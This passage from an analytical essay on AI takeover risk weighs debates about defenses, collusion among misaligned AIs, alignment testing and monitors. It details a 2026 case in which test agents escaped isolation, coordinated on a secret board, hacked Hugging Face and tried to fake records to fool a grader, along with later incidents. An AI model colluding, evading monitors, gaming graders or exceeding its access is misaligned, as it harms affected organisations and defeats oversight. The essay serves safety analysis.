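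Kokotajlo made the same objection to the wearable devices that Buterin expects to protect people from any infection. Tom Davidson doubted that an AI could hold back such work undetected. If it kept missing insights it should have had, people might notice and train it to stop, which might also remove its misalignment.

Kokotajlo thought an AI could easily hide that it was neglecting some defenses on purpose. He compared it to OpenAI, whose leaders, if they cared a lot about preventing concentrations of power, would presumably fund better ways to govern companies like theirs and lobby to make them mandatory. In his view, they don't, but this proves little about their motives because there is no consensus that they obviously should. Similarly, OpenBrain's AI could conspicuously fund all sorts of defensive projects and leave out the few that would stop it.

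Davidson then proposed a test in which OpenBrain's employees, who don't want to die, ask the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts have a great idea that the AI missed, that is some evidence of misalignment, and the company can train against it.

An AI's omissions are hard to judge because honest lists differ too. Suppose two panels of experts each name 50 projects and agree on 30. Each panel has innocently missed 20 of the other's projects, so an AI that also missed 20 would look normal. But which projects it missed could still suggest bad intent. If the experts had marked in advance the five projects that would most hinder a takeover, and the AI omitted 20 of a panel's 50 at random, it would omit all five less than 1 percent of the time.

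This test would not catch an AI that listed the five projects and then did them badly. It also couldn't show whether an AI had left out ideas that no expert had thought of, and a superintelligence's best ideas would mostly be of that kind. At best, the test ensures that people get the defenses human experts can think of, as long as somebody also checks the work.

Kokotajlo answered that people would not act on the results. He said outside experts could list the ten best ways to keep OpenAI from gaining unaccountable power, and quite plausibly the company would be doing none of them. Nobody is making a fuss about that, he added, and a fuss would not work. Lukas Finnveden disagreed that a fuss would not work. He thought a few nonprofits would have little effect, but most of civil society and the US government together would have a lot. In his view, a company has that kind of power over its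 own AI, so OpenBrain could get results if the whole company were determined to.

Kokotajlo accepted this. He had been imagining a company whose leaders trust the AI and worry about China and terrorists, while a few junior employees are suspicious. So the test could work for a company that already distrusts its AI, but the leaders in AI 2027 think they have solved alignment and would see no reason to run it.

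Eli Lifland, another contributor to AI 2027, thought it mattered more whether people could learn to measure alignment by 2028 than whether they could build an aligned AI by then. A reliable measure of alignment would give the leaders a reason to distrust a misaligned AI, so misaligned AIs would have to keep people from finding such a measure. Lifland thought superintelligent AIs could probably do this, but that having to do so might seriously constrain AIs only somewhat more capable than people.

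Yudkowsky is more pessimistic about checking in general. In the MIRI version of his list, he writes that an AI whose plans people can fully understand in advance must be much weaker than they are in that field. His example is a person from the thirteenth century who sees a correct design for an air conditioner and still cannot tell why the air comes out cold.

The example is less discouraging for defenses than for plans to save the world. The person from the thirteenth century could switch the machine on and feel the cold air. Similarly, buyers can check that a filter removes particles without understanding how an AI designed it. But they would not know to look for a hidden second function, so they should prefer devices too simple to contain one.

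### Copying the attacker's strategy

Suppose some people do have a trustworthy AI. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" gives a reason to think they could compete with a misaligned AI. It holds that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-term future, people with similar resources and an equally capable aligned AI could use a matching one, gain similar influence, and decide later what to do with it.

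The name comes from a proof that the second player in games such as tic-tac-toe can't have a strategy that always wins. If such a strategy existed, the first player could make any opening move and then follow it, since an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who has it. Both players would then win, which is impossible. Christiano's version is much looser because the world is not a symmetrical game. He treats it as an assumption for arguments about alignment and discusses ways it could fail.

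For example, suppose people with aligned AI control 70 percent of the world's computers, factories and money, and misaligned AIs control the other 30 percent. The misaligned AIs find a way to double their holdings every year. The aligned AI can find it too, so after ten years each side has 1,024 times as much as before and the split is still 70 to 30. People have kept most of the power without defeating the misaligned AIs, and nobody has pulled far ahead. This is close to the world Buterin wants.

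The result changes if keeping an AI aligned slows the growth of people's holdings even slightly for many years. If those holdings grow by a factor of 1.8 a year instead of 2, people's share falls below half after about eight years and to 22 percent after twenty.

The assumption can fail in several other ways:

- **People have no aligned AI to begin with.** If all the capable AIs are misaligned, as in the race ending of AI 2027, nobody can do the copying on people's behalf.
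- The misaligned AI uses an attack that people cannot copy to any advantage. An AI that doesn't breathe can release a plague, and releasing another one in return would protect nobody.
- People need food, clean air and a habitable planet. Machines can spend everything on growth or war.
- The misaligned AI is willing to break the law, or to rebuild the whole economy for war before anyone else will.
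- People are easier to manipulate than their AI is. They may also give resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, as Christiano worries.
- People insist on understanding each plan before they approve it. They then can't copy plans that are too complicated for them.

The last problem is that an AI limited to actions its user understands is easy to supervise but may lose to one without that limit. Christiano argues that an aligned AI should instead do what its users would want if they had thought it through, which includes gaining resources that remain under their control. This would make the AI more competitive, but people would depend on its judgment of what they want, so they would need to be surer that it was aligned.

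### Whether misaligned AIs would side with one another

People could try to do without a trustworthy AI by having untrustworthy ones check each other. Yudkowsky thinks this would fail. In one of his examples, an AI that secretly wants to make staples designs tiny machines, and an AI that secretly wants to make paperclips inspects the designs. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any inspector that approves them. If the inspector can verify this commitment, it has good reason to accept. People can't join the arrangement because they can't read a superintelligence's code well enough to know whether it will keep its word.

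He also offers a version without such commitments. The designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in its design, and a clever enough inspector can see that this new system would divide the universe between the designer and the inspector.

Both versions require AIs to understand one another far better than people understand AI. Today's neural networks are hard for anybody to interpret, so the argument has little bearing on weaker AIs. But AIs might be dangerous together even without that understanding. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, which would give them the advantage if they coordinated.

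If there are several superintelligences and all are misaligned, Finnveden expects them to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. A commenter, GideonF, thought this was not obvious, because one of three misaligned AIs might do better by helping people defeat the other two in return for, say, 80 percent of all future resources than by taking a third.

Davidson similarly argued that if just one AI sides with people, it can inform on all the others. He also compared the plotting AIs to revolutionaries, who often turn on one another after they have destroyed the rule of law.

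How much people must offer an AI to inform on a takeover depends on what it could gain by taking part. Suppose a joint takeover is certain to succeed and would give each of three AIs a third of all resources. An AI promised 80 percent for informing does better by informing if it thinks there is more than about a 42 percent chance that people will keep their promise. If people offer 5 percent instead, even an AI that fully trusts them should inform only if the takeover has less than a 15 percent chance of success. These figures assume that failure leaves the AI with nothing and that it values each additional share of resources equally.

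Finnveden had further doubts about relying on deals:

- The AIs would not depend on one another's promises, because they would try to arrange matters so that each still had bargaining power after the takeover. He said that evidence that this is very difficult would make him think a joint takeover less likely.
- A plan that gives AIs a large share of future resources involves a serious loss, and its supporters should say so.
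- People might be unable to judge which AI was telling the truth about the others.

On the second point, Davidson replied that a few people could make a credible offer without all of humanity agreeing. Finnveden thought that, without a government involved, a few people would find it hard to give an AI legal rights that others were unlikely to take back, or weapons to enforce the bargain. He added that an AI that wanted little might be happy with a large amount of Bitcoin.

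They also disagreed about whether people could judge accusations. One proposed method is debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Finnveden expects debate to fail eventually, because the truth may depend on information the judge cannot get, or because a dishonest AI may hide a mistake in a very long argument. Davidson replied that some evidence would be easy to understand, such as an AI's attempt to copy itself out of the company, or experiments showing that it had known an answer and kept quiet. The plotters could choose plans too complicated for an informer to explain, but he pointed out that this would leave them with fewer plans.

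Thane Ruthenis, who expects a superintelligence to betray people once it no longer needs them, doubts that verification would help. He thinks that if people asked it for tools to check that it will comply, it would secretly make the tools useless. In his view, even a mathematical proof would not be safe, because the AI could exploit errors in the program that checks the proof or in people's understanding of what the proof means.

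This objection is strong against a long-term bargain with an AI far more capable than people, but weaker against rewarding an AI for information that people can check immediately. If an AI reveals the location of a server where another AI has hidden a copy of itself, engineers can inspect the server without using the informer's tools or believing anything else it tells them.

### The same flaw in every company's AI

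At least one AI is more likely to inform on the others if the AIs differ from one another. Suppose there are ten AIs and each has a 10 percent chance of informing on the rest. The chance that at least one informs is 65 percent if they decide independently, but only 10 percent if they all think alike and so make the same decision.

The same arithmetic applies to finding an aligned AI because, as Demski noted, companies train their AIs in similar ways. He added that text from one AI in another's training data has already made the second behave like the first.

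Suppose five companies each have a 30 percent chance of building a misaligned AI. If the risks are independent, the chance that all five build one is about 0.24 percent. But suppose 20 of the 30 percentage points come from a flaw in methods that all the companies use. Each company's own risk is still 30 percent, but the chance that all five AIs are misaligned rises to just over 20 percent, and it would still be 20 percent with a hundred companies.

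AIs from different companies do not share all their flaws. Another participant in the discussion, StanislavKrym, noted in July 2025 that xAI's Grok had major alignment problems that the Chinese model DeepSeek did not. But rival companies can see public misbehavior like this and avoid it. Flaws that nobody notices, such as behaving well only under observation, seem more likely to spread through methods the companies share.

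AIs with the same flaw can still be rivals. Two AIs that each want to control everything are rivals, and each could have a reason to expose the other. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated in breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026, but they all came from one company, so the incident shows little about whether AIs from competing companies would cooperate.

AI-run defenses depend on the defending AI being trustworthy at the moment another AI attacks. Suppose they stop 90 percent of takeover attempts if the defending AI is loyal. If it isn't, only the defenses that work without AI remain, and they stop 30 percent. Under the earlier model, these figures give the following overall chances of surviving an attempt and the following reductions in the standard for alignment.

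| Chance that the defending AI is disloyal, given an attack | Chance of surviving the attempt | Acceptable misalignment, compared with no defenses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 10 times |
| 10% | 84% | 6 times |
| 50% | 60% | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 36% | 1.6 times |

If the AIs share a flaw, an attack by one is evidence that the others are untrustworthy. A defender that seemed 90 percent likely to be loyal before the attack might seem only 50 percent likely after it. Improving defenses that need no AI would then be especially valuable. In the third row, increasing their success rate from 30 to 60 percent would raise the overall chance of survival to 75 percent and the acceptable misalignment from 2.5 to 4 times.

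### Why trustworthy AIs may still fail

An aligned AI at the frontier might not be enough to keep the world safe. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher now at the Astera Institute, argues that good AIs would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most kinds of mental work about as well as people.) He says that attacking is often easier than defending, that people would not trust even a good AI with the powers it needs, and that the good AI would have limited resources. He doesn't expect better cybersecurity, international coordination or societal resilience to solve these problems.

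The first reason is the balance between attack and defense, and nuclear weapons are a clear example. In the comments on *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, Seth Herd calls them the biggest risk and recommends Byrnes's discussion of defending against them. A good AI can't make a city survive a nuclear explosion, so it would have to prevent the launch, perhaps by gaining control of weapons or command systems that no government would willingly hand over.

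The post that Herd was commenting on, *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, helps explain the problem of trust. A defensive AI works for people or organizations that have to obey the law, while a misaligned AI can break into servers, steal money and hire people with it. The post compares the roles a defensive AI could have:

- A security company's AI has few legal options outside its clients' own computers.
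- Police AI has wider powers, but only within one country and only after a crime.
- Military AI can act abroad at the risk of starting a war.
- Secret services might act outside the law, and discovery could also lead to a conflict.
- An AI that advises a head of government, or takes over the functions of a state, would have the most freedom and would need the most trust.

Suppose a misaligned AI copies itself to a data center abroad, and an American company's defensive AI finds it there. The defensive AI might be able to delete the copy in seconds, but it would have to break into the data center illegally. The company could instead call the foreign police, who might take days to act. If the misaligned AI used only legal persuasion to get its way, police would have no grounds to act at all. The owner of a dangerous AI might also refuse to shut it down because he doubts it is dangerous or wants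 it to take over.

Law-abiding defenders have some advantages, including money, staff, public credibility and help from the authorities. Human police also have to obey the law, and they usually keep crime under control. But criminals are a small minority who depend on the rest of society, while a misaligned AI might be neither outnumbered nor dependent.

Byrnes sees only a few ways out, all of them extreme. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, use friendly AIs that act without waiting for human permission and do not accept correction, or build an enormous defense against all AGIs after one had caused a catastrophe. He thinks these are unlikely, partly because responsible people would be reluctant to use AI aggressively and partly because a mistake could be disastrous.

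The second option undermines the argument for resilience. If people can't correct the friendly AI, they have to get its alignment right before they give it power. This is another critical try, and resilience was supposed to make succeeding on such a try less important.

Buterin's preferred kind of defense avoids some of this problem. He wants to "armor the sheep" instead of hunting the wolves, partly because a powerful AI could take over a system built for hunting and use it to attack. Filters and secure software don't need to break into anyone's data center, so people don't have to trust them with dangerous powers.

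Kokotajlo agrees that armor is better where feasible. But societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor is impractical. He thinks superintelligence is similar, in that the most powerful AIs at any given time have to be aligned, though it may be acceptable for weaker ones to be misaligned. On this view, resilience can loosen the alignment standard for most AIs but not for the strongest.

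Byrnes remains pessimistic. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, from early 2026, he said that if he had to pick a number, he would put the chance of doom at 90 percent. He mainly worries that the most powerful future AIs will come from a different approach, closer to how the human brain learns, and will behave very differently from today's obedient language models. If so, the good behavior of current models is poor evidence that their successors will behave well. But current models would also be less likely to share their successors' flaws, which makes them better candidates for guards, though they would still have to be capable enough to notice what a stronger AI was doing.

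### Defenses that need little trust in AI

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* sorts defenses by the kind of AI they need. Some need no AI, some need an AI too weak to take over, and some need an AI that could take over and so must be reliably aligned. Relying on the last group takes almost as much alignment as having no defenses, so only the first two groups can do much to make up for poor alignment.

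Physical measures are the simplest to check. Engineers designed respirators, fiber filters and hand-operated valves long before modern AI, so no AI could have put a flaw in the designs. The remaining risk comes from factories that AIs run. Buyers can reduce it by testing random samples and ordering from several manufacturers. Governments can also buy equipment now, before any AI has both the ability and a motive to tamper with it.

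Formal verification lets people use software written by an AI they don't trust. They first write an exact statement of what the program must never do, such as give access without a valid key. The AI then writes the program and a mathematical proof that it meets this requirement. A small program checks each step of the proof and rejects the proof if any step is invalid, whether the AI made a mistake or tried to deceive.

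Ruthenis's objection applies here, since a superintelligence might find an error in the checker. Engineers can make that less likely by keeping the checker short enough to inspect line by line and by running several checkers that different teams wrote independently. They also have to choose the right property to prove. A proof that nobody can log in without a key does not help if the AI can persuade an employee to hand over the key.

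Narrow tools do one job that doesn't require making plans. For example, companies that make DNA to order could use a program that compares each order with known dangerous sequences and flags close matches. Inspectors can test the program by placing dangerous orders and counting how many get through. This works well for known threats, but recognizing entirely new weapons requires much more knowledge of biology. If a general AI supplies that knowledge, the screening again depends on trusting that AI.

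| Defense | Role of AI | Alignment required |
|---|---|---|
| Respirators, filters, stored food, manual controls | None, or manufacturing that people can inspect | None, if people control the design and test samples |
| Software with checked proofs | Writes the code and the proof | Almost none, if the checker, hardware and stated requirement are sound |
| Narrow screening and detection tools | Does one task that people can test | Little, but people must protect the tool from tampering |
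| General AI that patches software or advises officials | Makes many decisions that people check only in part | Substantial, and it should not share the attacker's flaws |
| Powerful AI that hunts down or fights other AIs | Acts faster than people can supervise | Nearly as much as for the strongest AI, because its failure could be a takeover |

Yudkowsky's list offers some support for this ordering. He allows that a superintelligence might not beat a person at something as simple as tic-tac-toe, but expects it to win in complicated areas that people understand poorly, such as the human mind. Checking a proof is fairly close to tic-tac-toe, and defending an official against persuasion is at the other extreme. This is unfortunate because Buterin's main remedy for persuasion is a personal AI almost as capable as the persuader.

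The defenses that require the least trust in AI are often the slowest to put in place. A general AI can start reading an official's messages the day after the AI is released, but water companies take years to install manual controls and retrain their staff. Rewriting old software so that its most important parts have proofs is also slow, although AI could speed up the work a lot without anyone having to trust the AI. If people wait to start on these slower defenses until they distrust their AIs, they may have time only for the defenses that those AIs supply.

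## Checking whether survivable failures teach enough

People usually start to distrust an AI after it has done something wrong. In the ten-generation model, defenses were worth far more if people repaired a flaw after the first takeover attempt they survived, and people might learn sooner from smaller failures. This works only if weaker AIs misbehave in ways that people survive and the repairs also hold for stronger AIs. Dozens of incidents in 2026 met the first condition, but the two camps disagree about whether the repairs would hold.

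### Learning a lot and learning enough

Replying to Yudkowsky's 2022 list, Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky often conflates the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expects people to learn a lot from trial and error, so that they can develop alignment methods much as engineers develop other technologies. Marks made a similar complaint and added that AIs may start deceiving people before they are good at it, which would give researchers several chances to catch the behavior and try remedies.

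Yudkowsky also rejects the second claim, and asks whether people will learn enough. One of his readers compared the exchange to a painter asking whether she will sell enough paintings to cover the rent, and hearing that selling paintings brings in money.

Yudkowsky doubts that survivable failures teach enough, mainly because lending people ten dollars does not show which of them can be trusted with a billion. Even a borrower who has not changed can work out that ten dollars is not worth stealing and a billion is. An AI also becomes more capable between the test and real use. He compares this to a Greek city choosing a dictator by watching how a boy behaves while the boy knows people are watching and adults can still punish him.

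The disagreement depends on how often misaligned AIs slip up. Suppose a lender thinks a borrower is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, and honest borrowers always repay. If dishonest borrowers repay 99 percent of small loans, ten repaid loans raise the lender's confidence that the borrower is honest only from 50 to about 52 percent. If they repay only 80 percent, ten repaid loans raise it to about 90 percent. Marks in effect expects weak misaligned AIs to slip up often, while Yudkowsky expects the slips to have nearly stopped by the time they matter most.

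Researchers have some advantages over lenders. They can often read an AI's written reasoning, rerun the same situation thousands of times, and stage a fake chance to steal the billion. The fake chance works only while the AI can't tell it from a real one.

Since both sides expect people to learn something, general arguments won't settle how much. Records of successive models could help, especially on these points:

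- The share of a new model's serious failures that are of a familiar kind. Suppose a new generation would have a 10 percent chance of a dangerous flaw. If nine in ten such flaws are of a kind researchers have already seen, and their repairs hold, the chance falls to 1 percent. If only half are familiar, it is still 5 percent.
- Whether a repair lasts into the next model or the company has to make it again.
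- How much time passes between the first sign of a failure and somebody stopping it.
- Whether researchers can predict in writing how the next model will misbehave.

### Missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off many of the usual safeguards and meant to keep each agent (a copy of a model working on its own task) away from the internet and from the other agents. The agents got around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

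Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorized message board. The agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations.

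Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says none of its own customers' data was affected.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, locked the remaining agents out on 13 July, and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, and announced this on 21 July.

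OpenAI had received several warnings before then, according to its technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Sign of trouble | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use the message board and saw forbidden internet access | Did not stop the activity |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to a test whose agents were using the board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
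| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic crashed an internal service, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | Shut the service down, rebuilt it, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of internal credentials | Stopped the tests and traced the agents' activity |

The first agent had left a note for others on 12 May, so the behavior continued for almost ten weeks before anyone who understood it stopped it. The managers who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

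The days after the outage were close to a test of whether repairs work. OpenAI closed the route the agents had used, which also erased their message board. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a different route and built a new board. OpenAI had repaired its software, but the main model, which had been trained while the first board existed, still tended to look for other agents and ask them for help.

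OpenAI already had a monitor that could have caught the attack. The monitor used AI to read other models' written reasoning and flag misbehavior, but OpenAI did not run it on the hacking tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitor's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay described something similar at Chernobyl. By this account, at least two people had worked out in classified reports how that type of reactor could explode under the conditions in which one later did. Officials judged the technical fix too expensive and banned those conditions in the manual instead, but the control room did not display the value operators needed to obey the ban. People can learn from a failure, or even foresee it, without the knowledge reaching anyone who will act on it.

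### Why the agents did it

Wijk and colleagues found that agents realized the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined anyway because they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help other agents. Of the 533 agents on the message board as the attack gathered pace, more than 90 percent quickly took part. A month earlier, in late July, Fortune (2026) had instead reported that the models had not known they were hacking and might not have regarded it as cheating.

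Most of these agents had an impossible task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in the test, and 93 percent of the problems agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents had worked out how to get the correct answers by cheating, but believed an automated grader would read their records and reject those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's grader did not check how an agent got its answer, so the attack gained them nothing.

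At least a fifth of the agents whose records the investigators examined were clearly interested in tampering with those records, and about 7 percent succeeded in small tests of faking them. In every case the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated grader rather than a person. A few agents refused to join the attack, and some tried to stop others from transferring private data.

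These findings partly support Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), which calls the word "rogue" an anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues. The agents were trying to pass a test, as their training had rewarded them for doing, and had no plan to escape or take over.

But an ordinary goal did not keep them harmless. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale. Carlsmith had suggested preventing AIs from plotting together by denying them a private channel. OpenAI had given these agents no such channel, but they made one, even though they were nowhere near superintelligent.

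Less is known about how the models came to behave this way. The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had agreed not to examine how training produced the behavior. OpenAI examined this itself and found that this type of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced it. It believes the secret communication grew out of exercises in which agents were allowed to cooperate. Nobody outside the company has checked either explanation.

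METR had asked for this kind of check. According to The Decoder, METR proposed that companies log incidents of misbehavior and that independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the most serious ones, including how an AI's motives arose from training. One commenter on the July investigation wanted outsiders to have the kind of access that aviation crash investigators have, by law if companies would not grant it.

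### Whether the repairs reached the cause

OpenAI did much more after the attack than it had after the outage. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that by 18 August the company had paused part of its frontier training and moved resources to safety work. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

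It also began requiring the monitor whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. Staff who receive a severe alert must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

These steps would help catch a repeat, but they do not change what a model tries to do. To change that, OpenAI is adding training that rewards agents for stopping when a task is impossible and for distrusting instructions from unauthorized agents. This training targets the causes, if OpenAI has identified them correctly.

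OpenAI also ran the same hacking tests with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software in place, and the models were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. This shows that the instructions and software held the behavior back, and the tendency could return wherever they are missing.

Three later events give some idea of how well the repairs worked.

On 20 September a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained it and paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and they succeeded using previously unknown flaws. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI fixed these flaws and said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while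 hiding from its monitors.

METR and Redwood were less reassuring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that their pilot review earlier in the year found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

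On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits. This was the same general kind of failure as in July, in a newer model, but this time the company found the problem in its own tests before release.

The last event was a new kind of failure, and a safety measure may have caused it. On 18 November, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that the behavior came from training models to resist prompt injections, which are instructions that attackers hide in text an AI reads.

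By the measures above, the record is mixed. OpenAI's response time fell from almost ten weeks in the spring to what looks like a single day in September. The repairs to its systems lasted only until agents found another way out. The evidence on whether the new training carries over from one model to the next is thin and not very encouraging.

### The same failure at other companies

Other developers had similar incidents. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists several:

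- Between April and July, Anthropic's Claude models entered the systems of three real organizations, because a misconfigured test environment had given them internet access.
- In May, Google's Gemini did the same to three companies, also because of a misconfigured environment.
- In June, an OpenAI research agent got into an Australian government website for Medicare statistics.
- In July, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false anonymous tip about a homicide.

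Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic disclosed the three intrusions on 30 July, more than three months after the first. One of its models had planted malicious software that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic then halted its outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

None of these incidents did serious lasting damage, as far as anyone has reported. But companies are repeating one another's mistakes, which they could avoid more easily if they published more. The security company Manifold keeps a list of 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents caused harm their operators hadn't intended. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026), the median time from the start of an incident to its disclosure was 70 days, and only 24 percent of the disclosures fully explained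 the root cause.

OpenAI's announcement came 10 days after the break-in started, but 70 days after the first note on the message board. OpenAI has since reviewed its models' activity and informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized actions by its agents.

*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten practices that three US agencies published in October for detecting, handling and reporting such incidents. The practices are voluntary, so companies can ignore them.

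An experiment in October tested the July lesson on another company's model. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian summary of published accounts, reports that the research company Trajectory Labs repeatedly told agents never to give up on an impossible task. They had to get official answers to problems that did not exist in a mathematics test run by Epoch AI. On 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website for administrators' passwords and private records. Epoch noticed and gave the agents a way to message its staff. In three hours it counted 487 messages and more than 200 attempts to access the private records.

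Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this. Because the instructions all but encouraged misbehavior, the experiment does not show how often the model would behave this way in ordinary use. It does suggest that impossible tasks affect models from different companies in similar ways, which would make this an example of correlated misalignment.

When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents recognized the copy, found the real server and reconnected to it. Researchers who want to offer an AI a fake billion dollars would likewise need it not to notice that the money is fake.

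### What the incidents say about stronger AIs

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI, told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening and could easily happen in financial markets too. OpenAI calls the July attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Both descriptions fit the facts, but we can't tell from them whether people are learning fast enough.

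Defenders can point to considerable evidence. Marks's prediction held up well, because agents broke the rules and tried to fake their records long before they could do either undetected. Hugging Face shut them out within about two days and recovered. The agents wrote down their reasoning in words that investigators could read afterward, and showed no sign of trying to alter it. OpenAI paused its training twice and withheld a model, steps that pessimists often doubt a company would take.

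Yudkowsky's side can reply with the same facts. People found out about the agents because the agents crashed a server, left tens of thousands of messages behind and tried to deceive only a grading program. A much stronger AI that was trying to deceive people would probably do none of this. The July lessons about monitoring would then help only if its written reasoning still revealed what it was doing.

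The motives may not carry over either. These agents were trying to get a passing grade, and OpenAI is training its models to give up on impossible tasks, which would do little about an AI that behaved well in every test because it was waiting for a better opportunity. Nobody saw such an AI in 2026, but one that was good at waiting would probably have gone unnoticed.

So the incidents are fairly strong evidence that people can learn from AIs about as capable as today's, but much weaker evidence about an AI capable of taking over. The July attack also shows that a company may go weeks without applying a lesson it already has.

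### Catching, fixing and retraining

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes a way to learn from failures deliberately. Developers train a model and test it for misalignment in many ways. If they find a warning sign, they look for its cause, go back to an earlier point in training, change something and try again. They release the model once the signs stop, and keep monitoring it.

The proposal covers AIs of roughly expert human ability. It assumes that ordinary training can align such AIs but sometimes fails, and that at least one known test would reveal a dangerous failure before it did irreparable harm. Anthropic expects about half a dozen good tests that work in largely independent ways to be enough. It wrote that it had seen essentially no natural case of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. The July attack fits this pattern, since OpenAI had a monitor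 that would have caught it but was not using it in that setting.

Developers who retrain until a model passes their tests can still release a misaligned one. Suppose each round of training has a 30 percent chance of producing an aligned model, a 65 percent chance of producing a misaligned one that the tests catch, and a 5 percent chance of producing a misaligned one that they miss. The released model then has a one in seven chance of being misaligned (5 out of 35), however many rounds the developers run. Better tests that cut the 5 percent to 0.5 percent would reduce this to about 1.6 percent. If each round instead had only a 5 percent chance of producing an aligned model, and still a 5 percent chance of producing a misaligned one that the tests miss, half of the released models would be misaligned.

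Learning can improve these odds by raising the 30 percent. But repeated attempts can also make them worse, because each change that removes a warning sign may only teach the model not to show it. Anthropic acknowledges this, and thinks developers with excellent and varied tests might run the loop safely thousands of times, while those with only two or three tests might run into trouble after a handful of rounds.

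It also says that both assumptions are likely to start failing with substantially superhuman AIs, which may be harder to align and may get around the tests in ways no person would think of. The proposal therefore accepts much of Yudkowsky's point about the critical try, but it argues that by then, AIs of expert human ability could do much of the research on aligning their successors.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a study in which AI systems did the research themselves and mitigated ten alignment failures. If AIs can do this reliably, developers could repair failures much faster than human researchers could. That matters most during a fast takeoff, when each generation of AI may last only weeks. But mitigating a failure is weaker than removing its cause, and somebody has to notice a failure before anyone can work on it. The ten failures were already known, so the repairs are little evidence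 about failures that an AI might hide.

AIs that repair other AIs must also be trustworthy, which was hard to ensure in the July investigation. Wijk and colleagues had too many records to read in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them, although about 5 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. They found that it often uncritically accepted the attackers' point of view, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also said they could not have done the work in that time without it.

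Automated researchers would speed up some parts of the loop more than others. They could suggest and test a change to training within hours. But the July behavior appeared only after OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some of which ran for days. Each new model would need a test on a similar scale before anyone could tell whether a repair had worked.

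## Choosing policies when the premises are uncertain

Governments and AI companies have to act before anyone can tell whether the repairs made in 2026 will still work on stronger models. They also have to guess how fast AI will improve and whether defenders can keep up with attackers. The two camps recommend different policies mainly because they make different guesses about these questions.

### Buterin's treaty and Kokotajlo's objection

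Buterin wants to gain time and keep power spread out. In *My response to AI 2027*, he favors a treaty on the most advanced hardware as the least intrusive and most robust way to slow risky AI. Chips that resist hackers would also help inspectors verify the treaty. He expects armed forces and their suppliers, which he considers the main source of risk, to demand an exemption. He thinks the danger might grow if only military AI kept advancing.

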